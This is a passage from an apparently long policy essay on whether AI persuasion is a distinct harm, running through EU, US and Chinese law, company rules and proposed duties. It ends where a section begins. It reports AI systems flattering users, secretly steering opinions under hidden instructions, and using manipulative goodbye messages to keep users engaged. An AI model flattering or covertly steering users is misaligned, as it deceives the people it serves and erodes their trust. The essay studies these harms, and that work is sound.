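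Persuaders also compete, so if both parties use chatbots of similar quality, some of their effects should cancel out, as those of rival advertisements do. Some AI persuasion does people good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, which reduced their belief by about 20%. Simon suggests that similar conversations might help people stop smoking. Anyone who regards a large effect on beliefs as a harm in itself would have to object to these uses.

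### What the doubters leave out

This is a strong reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections by texting strangers, but it applies less to an assistant that people choose to use. The woman in the year-long case opens the conversation herself several times a day, so no canvasser has to catch her attention. Reaching voters accounts for much of a campaign's spending, but a company whose assistant people already use pays almost nothing to reach them.

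Some of Tadepalli's evidence is also indirect. AI-generated advertisements are mostly one-way and lack the long exchanges that seem to make AI persuasive. Polls are wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then.

The eight-week experiment on basic income is much better evidence for the sceptics, because its users already used the assistant in their daily lives. But the instruction was mild, so the result doesn't show how much a company could influence users who ask for a long explanation of a disputed subject. Competition may not help in that situation, because rival persuaders cancel each other out only if the same person hears both, and someone who takes her political questions to a single assistant may hear only one.

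Better models could weaken the sceptics' case further. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, places current AI well within the human range of social influence but thinks it is reasonably likely to surpass the best humans soon. It could then entrench preferences that people would not have reached by reflecting well. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes. Neither forecast shows that today's assistants are entrenching such preferences, and McKenna's point about vigilance is a reason to doubt that AI's persuasive ability will rise without limit. If the forecasts are right, the same wrongs will do much more damage.

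### A helper that takes sides

People can protect themselves against a persuader they recognise, such as a car salesman. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) warns that people may not be on guard against a pitch from a chatbot that sounds like a trusted friend.

Suppose the woman reads the same sentence in favour of a basic income in a text from a candidate and in her assistant's answer about her rent. She discounts it in the text because the candidate wants her vote, but she may take it from the assistant as part of the help she asked for. The closest human case is a financial adviser who recommends a fund without mentioning that it pays him a commission. Most people would call that a betrayal of trust, and would say the same of an assistant with a secret sponsor.

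The two cases differ in how much she relies on the helper and how she might discover its influence. She sees a financial adviser a few times a year, about money. The assistant has also written her emails and explained her parent's illness, and the trust it earned there may carry over to politics. If the adviser's clients compare notes, they may discover that he sends everyone to the same fund. Comparing notes may reveal less to the assistant's users, because its wording changes to suit each question. Users in the eight-week experiment found the covert assistant only slightly more biased and trusted it no less, so their vigilance was weak.

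Sycophancy is even harder to guard against, because there is no sponsor to discover. People may catch a human flatterer when they overhear him praising a rival in the same words. An AI assistant can tell each spouse in a divorce that they are in the right, and neither will hear what it told the other.

However, machines are easier to investigate than people in some ways. The Times was able to come close to rerunning Grok under earlier instructions to see what it would have said, which nobody can do with a canvasser. Companies can keep records of chatbot conversations, while a canvasser's lie at the door usually goes unrecorded. After the South Africa episode, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. A company also has a reputation to lose, even though its chatbot doesn't.

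These checks work only if outsiders can get the evidence. A published system prompt doesn't show how training on user feedback has changed a model, and outsiders may have no older version to compare it with. Companies get bad publicity only for faults that somebody has found. People can often judge a human persuader's motives for themselves, but with an assistant they depend much more on the company or on investigators. This is the strongest reason for treating AI influence as a distinct problem, even when the wrong itself isn't new.

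### When everyone asks the same adviser

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different friend a yes-or-no question, and each friend, independently of the others, has a 30% chance of being wrong. About 300 people will hear the wrong answer, but it is practically impossible that most of them will. Now suppose all 1,000 ask one assistant that has a 10% chance of being wrong and gives everybody the same answer. Each person's risk of hearing the wrong answer falls from 30% to 10%, but there is now a 10% chance that all 1,000 hear it and none of them hears the right one.

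No individual user in this example has grounds for complaint, since the assistant was honest and more accurate than her friend. The contrast is smaller in practice, because real assistants don't give everybody the same answer, and real friends are less independent than those in the example, since they read the same newspapers and repeat one another's mistakes.

Schools and national broadcasters have given whole populations the same source of information and advice before, and authoritarian governments have used both for propaganda. But a broadcast is public, so people who disagree with it know what they have to answer. When an assistant makes the same argument in millions of private conversations, people who would dispute the argument may not know that others are hearing it.

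McKenna thinks this is the best reason to worry about persuasive AI, even if it is no more persuasive than people. Public debate needs a supply of arguments on different sides of a question, which McKenna calls a "marketplace of arguments". People take a long time to construct and spread arguments. AI can produce huge numbers of them within minutes, but only a few organisations have the resources to build and run the systems. Those organisations could come to supply most of the arguments people hear, and all of those arguments might be sound.

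McKenna also considers a worry drawn from John Stuart Mill, who held that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even about that side. If everyone relied on AI summaries, perhaps nobody would understand the reasons against a prevailing view. McKenna is undecided about this worry, because it is hard to spell out how having summaries available would make people stop arguing for themselves.

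Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, call generative AI a new "coordinating substrate", a medium that can bring many people's ideas into line, with effects that have no precedent in human culture. But they also describe experiments in which people converged without AI. Large groups invented similar categories for unfamiliar things because their members shared weak biases. These results hint at how a slight bias in a widely used assistant might add up across its users, although the experiments didn't test that.

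Sycophancy, the best-documented form of unintended influence, works against this kind of convergence. An assistant that agrees with everyone would leave a country as divided as before, or more so. Both problems could still occur together if people kept their opposing conclusions but stopped thinking of arguments their assistants hadn't supplied.

Convergence isn't always bad. If millions of people talked to an assistant and stopped believing in chemtrails, their views would be more alike and more accurate. It does harm when people converge on an error, or when good arguments disappear because nobody hears them. The case for expecting convergence rests mostly on reasoning about how few companies supply the most popular assistants. It still needs direct evidence that people who use the same assistant are starting to think more alike.

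Whether the harm is distinct therefore depends on which claim someone is making:

| Sense of "distinct" | Strongest evidence for it | Strongest evidence against it | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong that humans cannot commit | Training can produce manipulative behaviour that nobody planned | Swindlers, cults, hired advocates and careless manufacturers provide precedents for the separate features | A fairly firm no for today's assistants |
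| The same wrong, but far more of it | One edit changed Grok's answers across X within hours | Eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly moved opinions, and few voters replied to a campaign's chatbot | Firm about reach, weak about the effect on opinions |
| A familiar wrong that the usual safeguards fail to prevent | People trusted an assistant with a hidden cause as much as one without | Users and journalists noticed the changes to Grok, and investigators can rerun a model | A moderately firm yes for private conversations, less so for public ones |
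| A harm visible only across a population | A few companies supply advice to very large numbers of people, who could all be wrong together | Sycophancy pushes people in different directions, and direct evidence of convergence is lacking | Open |

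## What existing law and company rules cover

If AI systems mostly repeat old wrongs in more private settings, existing laws against deceiving and manipulating people may already deal with them. Much depends on how the influence in the year-long case came about:

- The company ordered it. A hidden instruction tells the assistant to favour a basic income and to mention the woman's fear of losing her job.
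- Training produced it. Nobody gave an instruction, but user feedback taught the model that discontented people reward agreement, so it agrees with her that promotion isn't worth having.
- The conversation produced it. The model has no such general habit, but she complains about work, it sympathises, its memory stores the complaints, and each new answer starts from a gloomier picture of her job.

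### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation by AI systems and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Both bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*. The Commission adopted guidelines on the bans the same month. These are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, so a court could read the law differently. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

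The ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if several conditions hold together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets them out:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. They must appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
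4. Her distorted behaviour causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Any assistant on sale in Europe meets the first condition, but Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to development before release, including training. A regulator who suspects that a company's training methods will produce an assistant that flatters users therefore cannot apply the Act until the assistant is released.

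Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or situations that make people easier to influence. Bringing up the woman's fear at one in the morning fits that description well, but an accurate sentence about a basic income trial does not, even if a secret instruction put it there. The guidelines exempt systems that appeal to emotions but remain transparent and give accurate information, though a company secretly promoting a cause would have trouble claiming to be transparent.

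Personalisation alone does not break the ban. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission's view that using AI to personalise advertisements is "not inherently manipulative". Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion.

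Under the Commission's guidelines, a system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody at the company intended it to manipulate people. The European Parliament also had the Act extended to cover distortion that is an effect of the system but not its aim. The company avoids liability only if the result was incidental and it took appropriate precautions. If training produced the influence, the case would therefore depend largely on how careful the company had been. A company that released a flattering model without testing it for sycophancy, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would have a weak defence, though a few days of flattery might not do significant harm.

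The guidelines also exempt misleading information that a model makes up by mistake, known as hallucination, if the provider has warned users that this can happen. The exemption would probably cover an invented trial result in one of the woman's conversations. It should not cover a model that regularly invents whatever suits the person asking, because the company could find and correct that pattern of errors. It also does not obviously cover selecting true reports to please the user, which misled even the warned users in Chandra's simulations.

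### Why a slow change of values can escape the ban

Suppose that by December the woman supports a basic income but has not acted on that opinion, so there is no decision for a regulator to examine. If she then votes for a party because of the policy, she has made a decision, but it is hard to name a significant harm that follows from it. The Future of Privacy Forum makes a similar point about data protection law, under which profiling people for political targeting could significantly affect them without significantly harming them.

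Her new priorities are more likely to lead to a harm the Act recognises. If she turns down a promotion, she loses money, and the guidelines count financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm. But she may know exactly what the job pays and how many evenings it would take. The assistant has changed only how much she cares about each, so it is hard to call her decision uninformed.

In its guidelines, the Commission partly anticipates this problem by extending the ban on subliminal techniques to techniques that influence how people form their values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this criterion highly subjective. But the woman reads everything her assistant writes, so the technique may not be subliminal. Even if it were, the regulator would have to find a distorted decision and a significant harm.

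The guidelines list cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors for judging harm, so a year of small pushes on one person can count together. The Act also protects groups, and scale is another factor, but the guidelines call for material and significant effects on individuals. A tiny shift in the opinions of a million people would probably not qualify, even if it changed an election.

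Causation may be the hardest condition to prove, because a regulator with one woman's chat history has no comparison group. But the regulator may not need direct proof that her behaviour changed. The Commission interprets distortion much as EU consumer law does, and under that law a practice need only be likely to sway the average consumer's decision. The average consumer is a poor standard, though, when the system writes each message for one person.

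Article 5(1)(b), the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, does not mention informed decisions, so it is better suited to changes in values. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that steers people with cognitive disabilities towards expensive medical products. The woman's grief over a sick parent is not a listed vulnerability. Her fear of losing her job might count if she were already in financial trouble, but a well-paid employee's anxiety probably would not. A regulator would then have to rely on the ban on manipulation.

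### Disclosure and consumer law in the EU

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* (2026) asks whether this will get anyone to stop using one. The woman has known since January that her assistant is an AI, and she can't learn about a hidden instruction from the notice. The notice might also make some users easier to persuade, since Tomaino found that people argued less when they believed they were talking to an AI.

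The AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 to help show that they comply. The code lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that they must assess. Its definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and mentions influence that spans many turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect. This definition is closer to the year-long case than anything in Article 5. But the risk must concern large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so the code gives the woman no remedy of her own. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and fine them.

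If a political party paid the company to promote a basic income, the EU's regulation on political advertising might apply. Since October 2025, it has required messages designed to influence a vote or legislation to carry a label naming the sponsor. Its definition of political advertising includes in-house activities, so a company's own campaign might also count. The woman would learn from the label who was behind a hidden instruction, which is what she most needs to know about it. The label wouldn't help if the influence came from training or the conversation, because there would be no sponsor to name.

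Consumer law covers unintended influence more easily, but it applies to a different kind of result. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses to mislead or pressure consumers in ways likely to affect a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy something. That does not include a user's support for a basic income, though it may include her decision to stay with an assistant because it flatters her. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that a proposed replacement for the directive would make explicit that continuing to use a service counts. On that reading, a regulator could object to sycophancy because it keeps users coming back, without having to prove that it changed anyone's values.

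The European Commission proposed the replacement, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It is not yet law. Parliament and the member states still have to take positions on it, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act already contains a similarly worded ban, but it covers only online platforms, while the new one would cover every trader with an online interface.

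It is unclear how far the Commission's proposal would apply to conversations with an AI assistant. According to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which describes a leaked draft, the forbidden designs include pre-selected extras, confusing double negatives and notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted the user. A court might treat an assistant's replies as part of its interface, but these examples concern screens and menus, so the list gives little guidance on what makes a reply unfair. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect people who deal with AI agents.

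The proposal would do more for someone in the woman's position because it would change the test of vulnerability to include a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Having a sick parent might therefore count, even though the AI Act's list leaves it out. But the Commission dropped a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, an idea from its impact assessment, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

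Adults would also be able to switch off features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so, according to The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Foreseeability matters if training produced the influence, because a company that rewards replies for bringing users back should expect them to come back. However, a flattering manner is harder to switch off separately than autoplay. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, described a right to turn off AI features that simulate a personal relationship to prolong use, which would suit an assistant better.

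Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Digital Fairness Act and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, comes closest to covering cases where the conversation produced the influence. Roeingh (2026) describes such a case in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, where an AI companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them the child may depend on the companion.

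The proposal would bar providers from using designs that simulate relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. It would also stop chatbots from using what they learned in a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it, for example when a child has mentioned suicide. These rules would cover general chatbots as well as dedicated companions. But Roeingh points out that the proposal doesn't expressly address training, which can make a model consistently agreeable without anyone designing it as a friend. It also wouldn't protect adults such as the woman, though adults can become dependent too.

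### Deception and free speech in the United States

The main federal law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice or use of a product. A company that advertised an impartial assistant while secretly instructing it to promote a basic income would risk violating the Act, because customers might well have chosen another assistant if they had known. The deception would be about the product, so it would hardly matter whether the arguments for a basic income were sound.

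The same reasoning works less well if the influence came from training, unless the company advertised honest advice but its system flattered users. Regulators could instead call the practice unfair, but they would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Under the Commission's 1980 policy statement, emotional and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A case based on a slow change in users' priorities would face much the same obstacle here as under the AI Act.

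States have passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, applies to systems that remember users, ask them unprompted questions about their feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human, and must have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for minors to take breaks. It also lets people sue operators whose violations injure them. Washington State's law, passed in 2026, also restricts manipulative techniques for prolonging a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot.

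These laws respond to the worst cases, such as the deaths of teenagers, and a crisis procedure might have helped some of the 19 users in Moore's study. But their definitions may exclude a general assistant that people use mainly for work. Neither New York's law nor California's forbids operators from promoting political causes to adults, though the woman would get a reminder that her assistant is a machine.

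A state that tried to forbid political persuasion by chatbots would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects political argument more strongly than commercial advertising. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Citizens United* (2010), it upheld requirements to disclose who paid for certain election broadcasts. A law requiring an assistant to name the sponsor of its political messages would therefore be more likely to survive in court than a ban on the messages, though neither ruling settles what a state may require or ban in a private conversation.

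Courts have said little about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. The judge also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, which doesn't bind other courts.

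If courts look for a human speaker, then of the three versions of the year-long case, the one in which a company deliberately argues for a basic income through its assistant could have the best claim to constitutional protection, because the company has a political message of its own. Sycophancy that nobody chose is hard to describe as anyone's message, so a state might find it easier to regulate than a deliberate campaign, although users could still claim a right to hear what the assistant says.

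### China's rules for human-like services

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered systems that imitate human personality and communication and engage users emotionally. It barred providers from leading users into unreasonable decisions by manipulating them with algorithms, misleading them or setting "emotional traps". It also barred them from making psychological control or addictive dependence a design goal.

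The draft went further than Article 5 of the AI Act on influence that builds up over time. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when users showed signs of addiction, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also need separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The consent rule would give them less data for learning what pleases people, but providers that monitor users' emotions closely also learn more about how to influence them.

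Chinese law does not protect users from influence that the state wants. Rules for generative AI from 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the draft for human-like services applied the same standard to training data. A company would be complying with the law if it promoted approved values in conversations, but would be at legal risk if it slipped in its own political cause.

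### What AI companies have promised

Company rules can be more specific than law because they describe how a model should answer. OpenAI's promise of objectivity in its own products applies to hidden instructions in ChatGPT. The 2025 versions of its Model Spec barred models from steering users towards an agenda through psychological manipulation, concealment or selective emphasis. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 do not allow businesses that build on its models to use them for political campaigning or lobbying.

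Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with the method of persuasion. It says Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Operators may restrict what Claude does, but they may not use it against the users it is talking to. The constitution also discourages engagement and reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, so it comes closer than any of the laws to covering the woman's change of values.

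A company's published rules for its models can't guarantee what training produces. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update in April 2025. Users also have little power to enforce such commitments themselves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a published commitment as a claim about the product and a breach as deception, which gives a small advantage to companies that promise nothing.

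Companies also set thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as a risk to track, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, investigations of misuse and limits on political uses. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale.

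The small effects in the eight-week experiment partly support OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and its Model Spec at least covers influence that is far from catastrophic. But without that tracking, OpenAI may be slower to notice if a new model is much more persuasive. Such a model would reach Google DeepMind's threshold, but an assistant could flatter millions of people for years without reaching it.

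| Rule | The company ordered it | Training produced it | The conversation produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Yes, if the technique is manipulative or deceptive and significant harm is likely | Yes on the same conditions, unless the effect was incidental and the company took precautions | Possibly, but the technique and the cause are hard to prove |
| EU duty to disclose an AI | Reveals the machine but not the instruction | Reveals the machine but not the flattery | Reveals only the machine |
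| EU code for general-purpose models | As a large-scale risk to assess | As a large-scale risk to assess | Only if it adds up to a large-scale risk |
| EU political advertising rules | Probably, if the message aims to influence a vote or legislation | No | No |
| EU consumer law | If it affects a purchase or continued use | If it affects a purchase or continued use | Possibly, if the company's design encourages it |
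| Proposed KIDS Act | Minors only, if the design fosters dependence | Minors only, and training is not expressly addressed | Minors only, with limits on memory |
| US federal consumer law | If the company misled users about its product | If its advertising was misleading or it caused substantial injury | Rarely |
| New York and California companion laws | Reminders and crisis procedures only | Reminders and crisis procedures only | Reminders and crisis procedures only |
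| China's rules for human-like services | Yes for emotional traps, but not for values the state approves | If the service fosters dependence | Partly, through duties to watch for dependence |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | OpenAI rules it out in its own products, and Anthropic bars operators from turning Claude against users | Both discourage it, but training can miss the target | Both discourage it, with little outside enforcement |

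## What a rule on such influence has to specify

Hardly any existing rules apply when an AI system's training or the conversation itself changes an adult user's priorities. A legislator who wants to cover these cases has to decide what triggers the rule, whom it binds, whether it requires proof of harm, and whether some users get more protection than others. These choices depend on one another. For example, a rule that doesn't require proof of harm has to define the conduct it forbids more precisely.

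### What sets the rule off

A hidden aim is the easiest trigger to explain. The regulator reads the system prompt, finds the passage about basic income and asks whether users could have known about it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out that in most current cases a person uses AI to produce manipulative content, so a rule can refer to that person's intentions. But OpenAI did not intend its 2025 update to be sycophantic. A company could also avoid writing an instruction by training the model with rewards for answers that favour a basic income.

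According to Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin see AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and would apply objective standards instead of requiring proof of a state of mind. A court would then ask what a careful company would have done.

The rule could instead forbid particular techniques, which a regulator can look for in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues add that exploiting people's biases makes bad choices more likely, so a ban on the method can prevent many harms. But such a ban is hard to word. Washington State's *ESHB 2225* forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. In the Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), critics called the bill's terms vague and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product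 features.

A precise list, however, covers only the tricks that legislators have heard of. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what companion apps write when a user tries to say goodbye. Clinging or coercive messages were more likely to provoke a backlash, while hints that the user was about to miss something could keep people talking without their noticing. A list based on complaints would probably include the clinging and coercive messages but omit the hints.

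California considered making a rule depend on what a company is trying to maximise. In September 2026 it enacted SB 1119, a law on children and companion chatbots that OpenAI supported (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a June draft that defined sycophancy as validating what a user wants, with engagement as the main purpose or effect. The draft banned it where it was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), bans "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". Anyone can apply those words by reading a conversation, but they may not cover a chatbot that calmly confirms a child's false belief, which the draft could have reached.

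A rule based on measured effects would avoid arguments about intentions and vocabulary. The regulator could set a limit on how far an assistant may move users' opinions. But this limit might prohibit clear explanations of good evidence, and it would permit lies that failed to persuade. Measurement is also difficult. The eight-week experiment needed more than 2,500 people to look for a small shift, even though its researchers already knew which opinion to measure.

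These triggers can serve different purposes in the same law. A hidden aim or a forbidden technique could be enough to establish a breach. Training on users' approval, which is only a risk factor, could create a duty to test. Measured effects could help a court decide how serious a breach was.

### Whom the rule binds

Suppose a think tank pays a company to promote a basic income through its assistant, which runs on another firm's model. SB 1119 binds the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users. Starting with the operator is sensible because it writes the system prompt and deals with users directly. But an operator that rents a sycophantic model may be unable to retrain it, and the developer, which can retrain it, may never see the operator's instruction to promote a basic income. Unless the rule also covers sponsors, the think tank can pay another operator instead.

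Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that each party should be responsible for what it controls, whether that is setting the training goals or monitoring and revising the assistant, and that parties that share control should share the duties. This suits the think tank's arrangement well, although each company will be tempted to blame the other. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would also bind both developers and operators, but not the software, which has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment.

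Lange leaves open who, if anyone, owes these duties when users download a model and run it themselves. No operator can slip a new instruction into such a copy, but it keeps any persuasive aim the developer trained into it.

### Harm and the passage of time

The EU's ban on manipulation requires a distorted decision and significant harm, so a slow change of values can fall outside it. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, must by law put someone else's interests first, and they can breach this duty without causing harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing.

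A rule on AI influence could likewise forbid the conduct without requiring proof that anyone changed her mind. The regulator would not have to argue about causation, but would sometimes punish an instruction that had no effect. SB 1119 sensibly lets public prosecutors enforce the law but requires a child or parent who sues to show actual harm. Treating every changed belief as a breach would go much too far, since honest explanations change beliefs too.

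The regulator should also be able to judge a pattern of replies. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes tests in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, an extremism research group, held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, and potentially harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The conversations had at most ten prompts, so they show how influence can build up over an hour but not over a year.

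*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the longer process as a cycle. A system observes what a user asks for and discloses, adapts its advice, and may change her judgement or her reliance on the system. Its updated memory and her next request then start the cycle again. The paper suggests asking whether this feedback corrects a pattern, maintains it or amplifies it. That question suits the year-long case well, but a regulator can answer it only if somebody has kept the conversations.

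Privacy proposals can make investigation harder. Rosenberg would stop makers of AI glasses from retaining data about users' behaviour. A draft federal bill of July 2026, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), would let chatbot providers keep chat logs for up to five years, which is long enough to investigate the woman's case.

### Children and vulnerable adults

From July 2027, SB 1119 will require operators that admit children to limit them to one hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be conscious, claiming a special understanding of a child, or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

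The phrase "reasonable measures" matters. California's governor vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept minors from using chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he thought it could lead to a total ban. According to Fox Rothschild, a New York bill that passed both houses would forbid AI companions to flatter users under 18 or offer them personal opinions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that a business group made the same objection to that bill's broad definitions.

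Rules for children also need a way to tell who is a child. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts Washington's law, which applies if an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, with Oregon's, which also covers operators that have reason to believe it. Washington's wording gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. California requires operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections meant for children.

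A similar test of status would work badly for adults. Grief and loneliness come and go, and an assistant would have to monitor everyone's mood to know who qualified. A better rule would protect every adult from an assistant that exploits a weakness it has on record or has inferred. That rule would cover the woman's fear of losing her job, whatever her salary.

### What the proposed duties reach

| Duty | Influence it reaches | Influence it leaves alone |
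|---|---|---|
| Disclose persuasive instructions and sponsors | Instructed influence | The effects of training, and persuasion that still works after disclosure |
| Ban undisclosed persuasive aims | Hidden instructions, including a company's own causes | Open persuasion and unplanned sycophancy |
| Restrict training on engagement or approval | Habits that a model learns from pleasing users | Hidden instructions, and sycophancy from earlier stages of training |
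| Ban real-time adaptation towards a persuasive goal | Arguments that change with the user's reactions | Fixed messages, and persuasion by sheer quantity of claims |
| Loyalty to the user | Instructions and training that serve the company at her expense | Convergence across a population, and mistakes from which nobody gains |
| User control over memory | Influence that builds up through stored conversations | Instructions, training and anything within one conversation |
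| Accuracy | False claims | True but selective claims |
| Access for auditors and researchers | Any influence that leaves evidence | None is forbidden by access alone |

Disclosure would help most obviously in the year-long case. A notice beside the answer could tell the woman that a think tank had paid for the remark about basic income, and she could discount it as she does the canvasser's. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to reveal referral fees and similar arrangements, but they don't think disclosure is enough. Users need time and skill to assess a conflict of interest, and an alternative if they dislike it. Users also can't see the options that an assistant left out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* adds that frequent warnings could overwhelm people or make them distrust everything.

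In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to promptly notify users who had received potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answers. This would extend disclosure to influence that nobody ordered, but only after the company had discovered it.

A ban on undisclosed aims must define them carefully, because most confidential instructions are harmless. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that secret instructions may breach an agent's duty of loyalty if they conflict with the user's instructions. One of its examples is a model that declines to provide information about a competitor's product. A narrower rule could allow that refusal and forbid only undisclosed instructions to change what users think or value.

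### Training and live adaptation

Several proposals would restrict the data used for training. A model bill from EPIC (2026), a privacy group, would forbid companies to train chatbots on minors' conversations and require consent to train on adults'. This would protect people's privacy but do little to protect them from influence, because an adult who refuses still gets a model shaped by other users' approval.

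Legislators could go further and restrict the goal of training. An early draft of California's SB 243, preserved by LegiPlex, would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. But banning developers from training on any sign of users' satisfaction would deprive them of a useful warning that answers are wrong or unhelpful. Lange treats engagement targets as a possible conflict of interest, which fiduciary law would require a company to eliminate, neutralise or stop acting on. In practice, a company might keep training on users' ratings and prove through separate tests that the ratings had not made the model more sycophantic. The attorneys general also asked companies to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.

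Rosenberg's most direct proposal is to ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on a person. He would also forbid agents to copy a user's facial features, voice or mannerisms to gain her trust. The ban would cover the simulated couple in the coffeehouse. However, any assistant that answers an objection is adapting to the user's reaction, so the rule would have to apply only when someone has given the assistant a goal of persuading. It would also leave much of AI's known persuasive ability untouched, because that ability depends more on supplying facts and evidence than on tailoring arguments to the user. For example, a company could show everyone the same long case for a basic income without breaking the ban.

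### A duty of loyalty

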